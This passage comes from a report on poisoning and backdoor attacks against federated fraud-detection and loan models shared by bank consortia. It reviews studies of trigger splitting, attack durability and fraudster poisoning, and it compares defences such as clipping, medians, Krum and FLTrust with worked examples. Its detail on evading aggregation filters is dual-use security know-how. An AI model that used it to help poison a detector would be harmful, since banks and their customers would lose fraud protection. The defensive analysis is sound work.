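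Later attacks are designed to last longer. In *SPA* (2025), three attackers were active for 100 rounds against a server with no defence, and the backdoor kept working more than 90% of the time for over 900 rounds after they stopped. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed its attackers after 400 rounds. Its new backdoor remained highly effective, while two older kinds gradually declined.

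A member bank could attack continuously or only occasionally, and occasional attacks are weaker. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies surveillance systems, reports that under plain averaging, backdoors reached an average peak of 77.1% with continuous attacks and 56.7% with sparse ones. It also found that the sparse attacks were harder to notice and that averaging in honest updates did not by itself remove the backdoors.

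Some published figures probably overstate how well attacks work. Dao and colleagues found that a mistake in the software for a well-known attack let it use inputs outside the possible range. Once they corrected the mistake, the attack became much less effective. Many studies also measure a backdoor only while the attacker is still active. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of attacks by several participants and found that 12 never tested the model after the attack had stopped.

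In these experiments, a backdoor takes tens or hundreds of honest rounds to fade, but a bank consortium's whole training run might last five. If an attacker plants a backdoor in the last round, the banks start using the model before any honest training can weaken it. As long as the attacker remains a member, it can renew the backdoor whenever the banks retrain. If the banks expel the attacker, restoring a model saved before its first false update would be better than waiting for the backdoor to fade, provided they can tell when that update happened.

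### Attackers who do not coordinate

Many attacks assume that several participants cooperate. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers this unrealistic among institutions, because an attacker would have to break into several well-guarded networks and keep the intruders in contact undetected. It presents an untargeted attack in which the corrupted participants never communicate. Each computes an honest update, then shifts it in a harmful direction by an amount based on past changes in the shared model.

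With 20% of the participants corrupted, this attack cut accuracy in recognising handwritten digits from 95% to about 14% when the server simply averaged the updates. It also succeeded against most of the defences the researchers tested. A server with a small trusted data set of its own limited the loss to about 7 percentage points.

In a group of ten banks, 20% is two banks. The most likely way to corrupt both without coordinating them is through a shared software supplier, and Mouri and colleagues name compromised software updates as a way to gain access. The attack thus removes one practical obstacle for such a supplier, but it makes the model worse for everyone, which few attackers would want.

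Independent attackers with different aims can interfere with each other. Nguyen and colleagues had eight attack in turn, ten rounds apart, each with its own backdoor. Every backdoor worked almost perfectly at first but had nearly disappeared by the time the next attacker acted. On one data set, the attacks also badly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Two gangs that had each bribed someone at a different bank might spoil each other's attacks and expose both.

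### Splitting a trigger between attackers

Attackers who cooperate can split up the trigger, the feature that sets off a backdoor. Suppose a gang wants the model to pass payments that leave a dormant account at a certain hour, for a certain amount, to a certain country. Four corrupted banks could each train on one of these conditions, so no update would contain the whole trigger. Researchers have reported that such attacks are stronger, last longer and are harder to detect than an attack by one participant with the full trigger.

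*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) compares two ways of splitting a backdoor trigger among attackers. The older method gives each attacker one piece, and the newer one gives them overlapping combinations of pieces. After 120 honest rounds, the newer method's backdoor still worked 99.5%, 79.5% and 57.8% of the time on three image datasets, compared with 64.6%, 70.7% and 0.95% for the older method. But as Lian and colleagues point out, the newer method needs 14 attackers and the older one is usually run with four, so the comparison does not show whether the overlap or the extra attackers caused the difference.

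In 875 paired training runs, Lian and colleagues separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them. They tested one attacker using the full trigger, several attackers each using the full trigger, and the same several attackers each using a piece of it. Adding attackers raised the backdoor's success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had been tuned equally well. Splitting helped when the pieces were far apart in the image, but usually didn't when they were close together.

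One attacker acting four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers acting once each. This is the most important comparison for banks because corrupting four banks out of ten would be hard, but one corrupt bank can attack in each of four rounds.

The split backdoors also did not work as their designers intended, because a single piece of the trigger was often enough to set them off. The best piece was typically 86% as effective as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models that had learned the trigger whole. All these tests used patches of pixels in images. If payments behave the same way and a gang split its trigger, the model might pass most transfers from dormant accounts, whatever the hour, amount or destination. The banks would then miss more fraud than the gang had planned, and would have a better chance of noticing that something was wrong.

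## Experiments on loan and fraud data

Most of the attacks described so far altered images or text, but a few experiments have poisoned models trained on loan data or on data resembling fraud. Their results need more careful reading because the cases that matter most to a bank are rare.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly. If 2 in every 1,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that flags nothing is 99.8% accurate but detects no fraud.

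Banks therefore need measures that focus on the frauds. Recall is the share of frauds the model catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1, the measure Roth and colleagues used, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a bank tests a detector on 100,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent. The detector catches 160 frauds and raises 240 false alarms. Then an attacker poisons the model so that it flags nothing.

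| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 160 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| False alarms | 240 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.72% | 99.80% |
| Recall | 80% | 0% |
| Precision | 40% | No alarms to judge |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0 |

The attack has made the detector useless but raised its accuracy, so a server that tested each round by accuracy alone would accept the poisoned model as an improvement.

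Recall and F1 reveal an untargeted attack like this one, but they can miss a backdoor because both stay the same if no test payment contains the gang's trigger. Researchers therefore add the trigger to test cases and report the attack success rate, the share of those cases that the model classifies as the attacker wants. A bank cannot do this because it does not know the trigger.

### Backdoors in Lending Club loans

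The best-known financial data set in this research comes from Lending Club, an American online lender. It holds about 2.26 million loans, each with one of nine statuses, such as "fully paid", "current" or "charged off" (the lender no longer expects repayment). In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided the loans by US state to simulate 51 participants, ten of whom trained a small neural network in each round.

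This paper introduced split triggers. On the loan data, the trigger consisted of unusual values in six attributes, including the numbers of bankruptcies, tax liens and long-overdue accounts. Three attackers each altered two of the six attributes in their training data and relabelled the altered loans as paid off. When all three attacked in every round, they made up 30% of each round's participants.

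The backdoor had a high success rate whether the attackers attacked repeatedly or each sent a single enlarged update. The model trained on loans was easier to attack than those trained on images. In most single-update tests, Xie and colleagues multiplied the attackers' image updates by 100 but their loan updates by only 30. Each update had a weight of one hundredth, so a loan attacker moved the shared model only about 30% of the way towards its own model. Ordinary accuracy on the loan data did not fall, which the researchers attributed to the network's simplicity.

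Twenty rounds after the attack, a trigger in attributes the model had barely used still worked 85.72% of the time, compared with 0% for a trigger in the attributes it relied on most. As with rare triggers, honest training seldom disturbs a backdoor in little-used attributes. The poisoning also left a trace by raising the importance of the six little-used attributes from 8 or less to between 28 and 82 on a scale from 0 to 100.

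The loan model could ignore bankruptcies and overdue accounts because its most important attributes included the principal still outstanding and the amount already repaid, which almost give away whether a borrower has paid off a loan. A bank deciding on a new application has neither figure, so it would have to rely more on the applicant's credit history, and bankruptcies might then be a poor trigger. The experiment shows that someone can plant a backdoor in a model trained on financial records, but this model sorts existing loans and does not approve new ones.

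Xie and colleagues also concluded that splitting the trigger made the attack stronger. Their main comparison was between three attackers and one, a flaw that Lian and colleagues later identified in this line of research. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues let the single attacker act three times, each time with a third of the poisoned records. The split attack still did better on the loan data, but worse on two of the three image data sets. Lian and colleagues tested only images, so it is still unclear whether splitting helps on loan data.

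Multi-Krum and Bulyan, two rules that discard updates far from the others, largely stopped the attack in the loan experiments. FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of participants whose updates resemble each other, did not, because it could not distinguish the attackers' updates from the honest ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that Multi-Krum worked because the task was simple and the honest participants' updates quickly became similar. Updates from a retail bank and a corporate bank might be much less alike.

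### A guarantee against small triggers

Later work on the same loans tried to guarantee that a backdoor would fail. *CRFL* (2021) divided the loans among 20 participants, limited the size of the shared model's parameters and added noise to them, so that a small trigger could not change the model's predictions. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave suspicious participants less weight and replaced the average with a kind of median before applying these protections.

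Zhou and colleagues describe how a dishonest bank could poison the shared model to win customers from its rivals. The bank trains the model to predict "charged off" for applicants with a particular number of mortgage accounts. Rival banks then turn away good customers. The dishonest bank receives the same model, but it knows which rejections to ignore and can take those customers itself.

In the experiment, the attackers trained a logistic regression model on loans with altered overdue-account figures and enlarged their updates in one round. The main tests had between 10 and 50 participants, including three to five attackers, who made up 8% to 40% of the total.

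The guarantee for each loan is a certified radius, the size of the largest trigger that provably could not have changed the model's prediction. If an attacker raises two attributes by 0.07 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, the size of the trigger is √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.1. That trigger could not have changed the prediction for a loan with a radius of 0.3.

With 4 attackers among 20 participants, the new method reached a radius of about 24,000, far larger than any trigger that fits on the scale. The formula gives a larger radius when the attackers have less weight, and the method had identified all four and reduced their weight. But a real consortium does not know who its attackers are, so it would have to guess the weights to use in the formula.

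The test also does not show how much protection the loan model needed. In the worked example the trigger had a size of 0.1, while even the weakest of the six methods compared had a radius of about 0.34. Zhou and colleagues do not report an attack success rate or a run with plain averaging alone. Their false negative rate is the share of attackers that kept an above-average weight, not the share of defaults the model missed.

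The proposed method's accuracy ranged from 73% to 79%. As the number of attackers among 20 participants rose from one to nine, accuracy stayed between 76.7% and 76.8%. Stable accuracy does not rule out a successful backdoor, which is meant to leave accuracy unchanged. Accuracy also does not show whether the model could recognise bad loans. "Fully paid" and "current" loans make up 86.8% of the data, so a model that classified those two correctly and missed every bad loan would have scored higher than any method in the study.

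### Five participants who reverse their updates

Accuracy and F1 can react very differently to an untargeted attack, as a simulation meant to resemble banking shows. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* simulated 20 institutions over 60 rounds. Five of them computed an honest update, reversed its sign and doubled it. The data consisted of 12,000 artificial records, about 30% of them in the class that stood for fraud or medical risk.

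The results below come from a test set of 2,400 records, about 720 of them in the smaller class. The last column is an approximation calculated from the accuracy and F1 in each row.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Cases found, of about 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest, plain averaging | 84.1% | 0.722 | 496 |
| Attacked, plain averaging | 67.7% | 0.030 | 12 |
| Attacked, with privacy noise | 66.3% | 0.024 | 10 |
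| Attacked, extreme values removed | 76.7% | 0.393 | 181 |
| Attacked, extreme values removed and privacy noise | 65.1% | 0.119 | 57 |

Under plain averaging, the attack lowered accuracy by 16 points but almost eliminated the model's ability to find the smaller class. At 67.7%, the attacked model was less accurate than one that always answered "no fraud", which would have scored about 70%. An operator who saw only the 67.7% might think the model was just mediocre. The model in the last row has the lowest accuracy in the table, but it found nearly five times as many fraud cases as the attacked model without a defence.

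Simple arithmetic explains much of the damage. Suppose 20 participants have equal weight, and for a given parameter each honest update is +1 and each attacker's update is −2. With five attackers, the average is (15 − 10)/20 = 0.25, so the model learns at a quarter of its normal speed. With seven attackers, the average is (13 − 14)/20 = −0.05, and the model begins to move in the opposite direction from the honest updates. In the study, accuracy under plain averaging stayed near normal when fewer than 20% of participants were attackers and fell to 32% when 35% were.

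At 25%, the loss was worse than a slowdown alone would suggest, probably because the participants' data differed. If the attackers held many of the rare cases, reversing their updates would have removed much of what the model could learn about those cases.

If only one bank in ten made the same attack, the average update would be (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7 times an honest one, so training would continue at 70% of its normal speed. To stop training, the bank would have to multiply its reversed update by nine. The result is therefore more relevant to a group of colluding banks, or a compromised supplier, than to one malicious bank.

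### Poisoning a detector that one bank controls

A fraud detector that a bank trains on its own data can also be poisoned, even though the bank, unlike a federated server, can see the records. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) poisoned such detectors in tests at the Politecnico di Milano, described in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*.

The study used two data sets of real transfers from an Italian bank, one with about 584,000 transfers and the other with about 471,000. Domain experts had verified the transfers as legitimate. The researchers then added frauds, nearly all of them artificial, until frauds made up roughly 1% of the data. The larger set served as the attacker's own data, and the smaller one was used to train the bank's detectors. The study did not involve federated learning or a dishonest insider.

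The attacker in this experiment is a fraudster who has infected customers' devices with malware. The attack has three steps:

1. The fraudster watches how a victim normally spends and makes small transfers that look similar.
2. The bank's detector accepts some of these transfers, so the bank stores them as legitimate payments.
3. When the bank retrains its detector, it learns from the false labels, and the fraudster tries larger amounts.

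The bank could inspect all of these records, but their labels would still be false, because the bank assigned them when it missed the fraud.

Paladini and colleagues attacked six kinds of detector over two simulated months, with thirty victims each time. Before the attack, every detector caught more than 90% of ordinary frauds, but precision was only 12% to 21%, so most of their alarms were false. A fraudster with little or no knowledge of the detector still stole between 41,995 and 388,342 euros on average, depending on the detector and the strategy. The detectors eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, often too late. Only about one or two in every 10,000 transfers were poisoned. A fraudster with complete knowledge of the detector went unnoticed and stole up to 1,029,231 euros.

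The amount of money stolen is a better measure for a bank than the attack success rate, because one missed transfer of 50,000 euros costs more than a hundred of 50 euros. But here the amount reflects both poisoning and disguise, since some of the transfers were disguised well enough that they would have passed even if the detector had never learned from them. The researchers compared weekly with fortnightly retraining and found no substantial difference overall. They did not include a detector that was never retrained, so it is hard to tell how much of the money was stolen because of poisoning.

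Full access helped with the defence. The researchers altered legitimate transfers to look like disguised frauds, labelled them correctly and added them to the training data. For one type of detector, this almost completely stopped fraudsters with limited knowledge, but false alarms increased by 13% to 83% across the detectors. A bank in a consortium could do the same with its own records, even if the server could not inspect them.

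The attack could also reach a consortium even if every bank were honest. A bank that had accepted the disguised transfers would train on them and send an update computed from false labels. The other banks' data would dilute the effect, unless the same fraudsters were active at several banks.

### How near these tests come to real banks

| Study | Data | Attackers | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
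| Xie and colleagues | Lending Club, 51 participants, ten per round | 3 | Attack success, accuracy |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lending Club, 10 to 50 participants | 3 to 5 in the main tests | Accuracy, certified radius |
| *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* | Artificial records, 20 participants | 5 | Accuracy, F1 |
| Paladini and colleagues | Real transfers, one bank, mostly artificial frauds | An outside fraudster | Money stolen; recall, precision and F1 before the attack |
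| Roth and colleagues | Artificial payments, five banks | None | F1 |

Among the federated studies in the table, only Roth and colleagues used a realistic share of fraud, and they tested no attack. The one attack study that reported F1 had about 30% positive cases, roughly fifty times the share in Roth and colleagues' data. A model trained on as few frauds as theirs might be easier to poison, since a handful of false labels would change more of what it learns about fraud, but none of these experiments tests this.

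Lending Club's loans were divided by state to represent 51 banks, but they all came from one lender, which asked borrowers the same questions, applied its own credit policy and used a single definition of "charged off". Real banks differ on all of these points. As in the prize challenges, honest updates were therefore probably more alike than they would be in a consortium, which makes false ones easier to find.

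### Boosted trees

Many fraud detectors are boosted trees, which a server cannot directly average. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a payment and gives it a score. Boosting builds many small trees in turn, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, and adds up their scores. Park, Ko and colleagues (2025) chose boosted trees in *Federated Gradient Boosting for Financial Fraud Detection* because these perform better than deep learning on tables of fraud data.

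A server cannot usefully average two decision trees. If bank A's tree first tests whether the amount exceeds 5,000 euros, and bank B's first tests whether the account is less than 30 days old, the average of 5,000 and 30 is meaningless. In one common design, each bank instead trains trees on its own data and the server combines them into one shared collection. In another, the banks build each tree together from summed statistics, and a dishonest bank could falsify its part of the sum much as it could falsify an update.

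When banks share a collection of trees, a dishonest bank's influence depends on how the trees' outputs are combined. Suppose ten banks contribute one tree each, and the model flags a payment if the total score is above zero. The nine honest banks' trees each give a mule's transfer +0.5, for a total of 4.5. If the tenth tree gives that narrow kind of transfer −5, the total falls to −0.5 and the transfer passes. If each tree had a single vote instead, the transfer would be flagged by nine votes to one. Limiting each tree's score would have a similar effect. A person allowed to inspect the tree might also spot an extreme score for an odd combination of conditions more easily than a change spread over thousands of parameters.

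*BRFID* (2026) tested a random forest, a related model that also combines many trees. Three participants trained it to detect intrusions in computer networks, and one of them flipped labels in its own data. The shared forest's accuracy remained stable at every flipping rate tested, while the attacker's own model became much worse. This is some evidence that a shared forest can withstand data poisoning, but the experiment did not use financial data or test an attacker who writes a tree by hand.

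Park and colleagues compared four federated boosting methods on a private data set with several kinds of bank fraud and on a public one. Their main findings were that, with honest banks, the models became less reliable when some banks had much more data than others or when banks joined and left, and that they had trouble with local frauds such as card skimming at cash machines. A bank could thus do some harm by withdrawing or contributing very little data, without falsifying anything.

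### Different columns and laundering networks

There is also no averaging when the parties hold different information about the same customers. Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of a bank that knows customers' balances and an online retailer that knows how they repay. Each party summarizes its own data, and the bank, which is the only one that knows which loans went bad, feeds both summaries into a final model.

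Withholding those labels did not stop the attack. During training, the bank sends corrections back to the retailer, and customers with the same outcome tend to produce similar corrections. An attacker who knows one customer's outcome can use this to guess others. In tests on images and film reviews, Xuan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and planted backdoors that worked more than 93% of the time. Ordinary accuracy fell by 2.4 points on one data set and by less than one point on the other three. The loan example is only an illustration.

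The most useful information for detecting money laundering is often in the network of transfers, which none of the loan experiments includes. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) tested backdoors in federated graph neural networks and names fraud and laundering detection as possible uses. *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (2024) describes a trigger that spreads through several links of a network when the parties hold different columns of data. A brief search up to early December 2026 found no tests of poisoning on laundering data, though they may exist. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) still calls the use of federated graph learning against laundering underexplored.

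That paper also points to a difference that could help the banks, which is that both banks in a transfer record its amount, time, direction and currency. If bank B altered its record of a mule's transfer to bank E, the two records would no longer match. The banks would need a way to compare them, and the comparison would not reveal a false label, because bank E has no record of whether bank B considered the sender a mule.

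## Filtering updates that the server can see

A consortium can do without secure aggregation and let the server see each bank's update, though still none of its data. The server can then compare the updates before combining them, and shrink or ignore any that look wrong. Researchers call this robust aggregation. It easily stops crude attacks, but it often treats an honest but unusual bank like an attacker.

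Suppose ten banks of equal weight train a fraud-detection model. One parameter sets how much a payment to a certain type of account raises the model's fraud score. Eight banks send an update of +0.02 for this parameter. The ninth, a specialist bank, is the only one that has seen a new fraud using such accounts, and it sends +0.30. The tenth is the attacker from the earlier example and sends −4.18.

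Plain averaging gives (8 × 0.02 + 0.30 − 4.18) / 10 = −0.372, which makes the model far less likely to flag activity as suspicious. The mean of the nine honest banks' updates is 0.46 / 9, or about 0.051, so a good rule would give a result close to that.

### Limiting the size of an update

Norm clipping limits how large an update can be. The norm ‖u‖ of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If it exceeds a limit C, the server scales the whole update down:

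u′ = u × min(1, C / ‖u‖)

In the example, each update is a single number, so its norm is its absolute value. With a limit of 0.05, the eight updates of +0.02 pass unchanged, the specialist's +0.30 becomes +0.05, and the attacker's −4.18 becomes −0.05. The average is (0.16 + 0.05 − 0.05) / 10 = 0.016.

Clipping has removed almost all of the attack, but also five sixths of the specialist's contribution. The attacker can still shift the parameter by −0.005 in every round. This adds up to −0.025 over five rounds, which hardly matters, but over 80 rounds it reaches −0.40, the whole change the attacker wanted, unless the honest banks push the parameter back. A lower clipping limit would weaken the attack further but also slow down what the model learns from everyone else.

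The limit applies to the update as a whole, so an attacker can put all of the permitted change into a few parameters. An honest update that changes 10,000 parameters by 0.02 each has a norm of √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2. An update that changes a single parameter by −2 has the same norm, and if the server gives it a weight of 0.1, it changes that parameter by −0.2. This is an extreme case, since a backdoor normally needs changes to many parameters.

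There is no particular number of attackers at which clipping suddenly fails. Each additional attacker adds another small pull.

### Taking the middle values

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. For parameter j, the median rule changes the shared model by

median(u₁ⱼ, u₂ⱼ, …, uₙⱼ)

The trimmed mean sorts the same n values, drops the c largest and the c smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2c.

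In the example, the sorted values are −4.18, then +0.02 eight times, then +0.30, so the median is +0.02. Trimming one value at each end leaves the eight values of +0.02, so the trimmed mean is also +0.02. Both rules remove the specialist's knowledge along with the attack.

The specialist would lose its contribution even if nobody attacked. If the tenth bank were honest and sent +0.02, trimming would still delete the +0.30. The new fraud would affect the shared model only after more banks had seen it. If two of the ten banks sent +0.30, trimming would remove one of those values and keep the other, giving (7 × 0.02 + 0.30) / 8 = 0.055. The median would stay at 0.02 until five banks sent +0.30, so half the consortium would have to encounter the fraud first.

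The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the banks are attackers. The trimmed mean gives the same protection only if c is at least the number of attackers. If a second bank also sent −4.18 and the server still trimmed one value at each end, the other −4.18 would remain and lower the result to about −0.5.

In their simplest form these rules also give every bank equal weight, however many records it declares.

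### Choosing the most typical bank

Krum compares whole updates and keeps just one of them. For each bank i, the server computes a score:

s(i) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to uᵢ

f is the number of attackers the server is meant to withstand. The server applies only the update with the lowest score to the shared model.

With ten banks and one expected attacker, the server scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the seven nearest updates. An ordinary bank scores 0, because seven other banks sent exactly the same value. The specialist scores 7 × 0.28² ≈ 0.55 and the attacker 7 × 4.20² ≈ 123. Krum therefore picks an ordinary bank's update, and the result is again 0.02. Krum also discards what the other nine banks learned about every other parameter in that round, whereas the median and the trimmed mean can use the specialist's values for parameters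 where it agrees with the others.

Multi-Krum, a variant, averages the updates with the lowest scores. If it keeps nine, it drops only the attacker's update and gives 0.051, the mean of the honest updates. This works only because the attacker's update is farther from the ordinary banks' updates than the specialist's is. If the attacker had sent −0.20, its update would have been closer than the specialist's. Multi-Krum would then have kept the attacker's update and dropped the specialist's, for an average of (0.16 − 0.20) / 9, or about −0.004.

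Krum works only if the number of banks, n, is greater than 2f + 2, where f is the number of attackers, so it needs at least five banks to withstand one attacker. Bulyan, which first selects updates with Krum and then averages the values nearest the median, needs at least 4f + 3 banks.

| Rule | Attackers tolerated among 6 banks | Among 10 | Among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, or trimmed mean with enough trimming | 2 | 4 | 9 |
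| Krum | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Bulyan | 0 | 1 | 4 |

### Comparing updates with trusted data

FLTrust judges updates by a standard of the server's own. The server holds a small dataset that it trusts and trains the current shared model on it in every round, which gives it an update g₀. It then gives each bank a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the bank's update and g₀, and sets negative scores to zero:

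Sᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, g₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them by trust score:

change = (1 / ΣSⱼ) × Σ Sᵢ × (‖g₀‖ / ‖uᵢ‖) × uᵢ

FLTrust gives no weight to a false update that points away from g₀, no matter how many banks send it. It therefore doesn't need an honest majority, but its protection depends on the trusted data.

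A two-parameter version of the example shows how much the filter can weaken the specialist's update. The first parameter concerns a familiar fraud and the second the new one. The eight ordinary banks send (0.02, 0), the specialist (0.02, 0.30) and the attacker (0, −4.18). If the trusted data contains no case of the new fraud, the server's own update is also (0.02, 0). The attacker's update scores 0, but the specialist's is almost at right angles to the server's and scores only 0.07. After rescaling, the specialist's update moves the second parameter by less than 0.0002.

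If the trusted data contains so many cases of the new fraud that the server's own update is (0.02, 0.30), FLTrust gives the specialist a score of 1 and the ordinary banks 0.07 each. The second parameter then moves by about 0.196. FLTrust thus passes on the specialist's discovery only if the trusted data already contains enough cases of the new fraud.

### Small groups of unlike banks

In a federation of 200 banks, perhaps ten would specialise in corporate customers, and their updates would form a recognisable group. A federation of ten banks may include only one such bank, leaving the server with no similar updates to compare with that bank's.

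Krum has particular trouble with small groups. With five banks and one expected attacker, it compares each update with only its two nearest neighbours. If three of the banks are retail banks with similar customers and the other two differ from them and from each other, Krum will choose a retail bank's update in every round, and the other two could train for months without contributing anything.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with filters that sort updates into groups. Some always form two groups and discard the smaller one, so they throw away honest updates even in rounds without an attack. Others allow any number of groups, but may accept tightly grouped malicious updates and reject widely scattered honest ones.

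A consortium has one advantage over a network of phones, because the server sees the same banks in every round. If one bank's updates always differ from the others in the same way, the server could learn to allow for the difference. However, it could also learn to allow for an attacker's updates if they are skewed in the same way over many rounds.

### Results on images

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. The tests used handwritten digits and small photographs, two training procedures, and data spread evenly or unevenly among the participants, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every participant joined every round, as in a banking consortium.

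The table gives average accuracy on the digits under model poisoning, mostly untargeted, when participants took one training step per round. Without an attack, average accuracy was 96.9% on even data and 93.7% on uneven data.

| Rule | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% |
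| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

On uneven data, Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than no defence. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can be from the previous round's result, reached 46.8% accuracy, about the same as plain averaging. Across both image datasets and both procedures, only FLTrust kept average accuracy near 80% on uneven data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for such data.

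The results on the photographs are less bleak. When participants trained for several steps per round, as banks would, all five rules in the table did at least slightly better than plain averaging on uneven data. The median reached 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for plain averaging, and was less than a point below its own result on even data.

The ranking also changes with the attacker's aim. The benchmark includes seven attacks that corrupt the training data, six of which plant backdoors. Norm clipping barely reduced their average success rate on the digits, from 77% under plain averaging to 76%. The trimmed mean reduced it to 69%, the median to 42%, Krum to 29% and FLTrust to 19%. A consortium worried about a bribed employee planting a backdoor might therefore choose Krum, while one worried about sabotage would do better with clipping.

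These averages are weak evidence about the specialist bank. The researchers gave participants different proportions of the same ten classes and measured accuracy over all ten. If a rule discarded everything one participant knew about a rare fraud, overall accuracy would barely change.

### Old rules with added updates

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue that the field does not need new rules. They propose improving two existing ones, the median and the trimmed mean, by making the updates more alike before the server applies either rule. In their method, FoundationFL, the server finds the update that lies farthest from the extremes, adds half as many copies of it as there are participants, and then takes the median or the trimmed mean of the whole set.

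The test used shopping records, which are closer to bank data than pictures are. The model had to sort customers into 100 groups by what they bought. Eight of the 40 participants were attackers who knew the server's rule and everyone's updates. The table shows the share of customers the model misclassified.

| Rule | No attack | Attack aimed at trimming and medians | Attack disguised by distance |
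|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 17% | 60% | 34% |
| Trimmed mean | 21% | 47% | 40% |
| Median | 23% | 48% | 49% |
| FoundationFL with trimmed mean | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| FoundationFL with median | 18% | 24% | 24% |

The disguised attack kept its false updates no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates were from each other. The trimmed mean and the median did worse than plain averaging against this attack. Even when nobody attacked, the trimmed mean scored four percentage points lower than plain averaging and the median six, so a consortium using either method would bear that loss in every round.

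FoundationFL avoided most of these losses. It also remained effective on handwritten digits when each participant had only four of the ten digits. This finding conflicts with the benchmark's pessimistic results on uneven data, but the benchmark did not include FoundationFL.

However, adding copies of a typical update puts the specialist bank at a greater disadvantage. In the example, the server would add five copies of +0.02. If two banks had seen the new fraud, the trimmed mean would fall from 0.055 to 0.042, because the copies give the typical update more weight.

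FoundationFL's mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it first appears, because the proof assumes that the server makes the added updates from clean data it holds. Fang and colleagues criticise other defences for relying on such data. They describe the assumption as a simplification for the theory, and their experiments do not use it.

### Attackers without contact on shopping records

Mouri and colleagues used the same shopping data to test XFED, the attack in which corrupted participants never communicate with each other. In the cross-silo version, 100 participants joined all 500 rounds, and 20 of them were malicious. The attackers did not know the server's rule or see anyone else's updates.

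| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.8% | 7.3% |
| FLAME | 74.0% | 21.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 73.8% | 30.4% |
| Median | 72.1% | 35.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 74.5% | 57.1% |
| FLTrust | 74.0% | 65.1% |

FLAME, a newer defence that groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, did worse than the simple median. Three other recent filters did worse still, leaving the model with less than 8% accuracy. Mouri and colleagues explain that such filters look for outliers, which XFED's updates are designed not to be, and include in full any update they miss. The median and the trimmed mean discard extreme values separately for each parameter, so they remove at least part of a false update that looks normal overall.

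The trimmed mean lost 43 points here, compared with 26 in the tests by Fang and colleagues, whose attackers knew far more. The two teams used different numbers of participants and training rounds, so these figures can't be used to rank the attacks. But Mouri and colleagues also ran an older attack aimed at the trimmed mean in their own set-up, and it reduced the score by only 21 points. An attacker can apparently do serious damage without inside knowledge.

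On handwritten digits, 5% of participants being malicious was enough to defeat FLAME and four other recent filters. Mouri and colleagues disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues, who concluded that plain averaging is adequate in practice. They recommend FLTrust if the server can obtain trusted data, and otherwise Multi-Krum, as long as fewer than 20% of participants are malicious.

### Disagreement over Krum

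The recommendation of Multi-Krum is hard to reconcile with other results. In the benchmark, Multi-Krum's average accuracy on digits under untargeted attacks was 57.2%, below the 62.4% of plain averaging. Fang and colleagues found that Krum kept the error rate on digits at 10% to 11% under six attacks, but the rate rose to 90% under an attack designed for Krum, so the rule seems to work well only against attackers who have not tailored their attack to it.

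Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case of this worry in *Hammer and Anvil*, which was part-funded by Royal Bank of Canada. Their attacker knows the server's rule and sees every honest update before sending its own. They tested backdoors in a model that recognises photographs, with 20 participants. A single attacker defeated Krum with a success rate of 97% and norm clipping with a rate of 90%. Two attackers defeated a rule that takes the median of group averages.

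The theory of Fenaux and colleagues orders backdoors by how far the false updates lie from the average honest update. Filters and clipping work against distant updates but let close ones through. Fine-tuning, or training the shared model a little further on clean data, erases backdoors planted by close updates but cannot remove strongly planted ones without ruining the model. A server that uses only one of these methods leaves a range of distances in which an attacker can succeed. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that the right pair of methods can leave no such range.

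In their experiments, Krum followed by fine-tuning withstood eight attackers out of 20, as did two other combinations, including one with FLAME. All three also held up when the data was uneven. The choice of filter still mattered, because norm clipping with fine-tuning failed against four attackers, and the median of group averages with fine-tuning failed against two.

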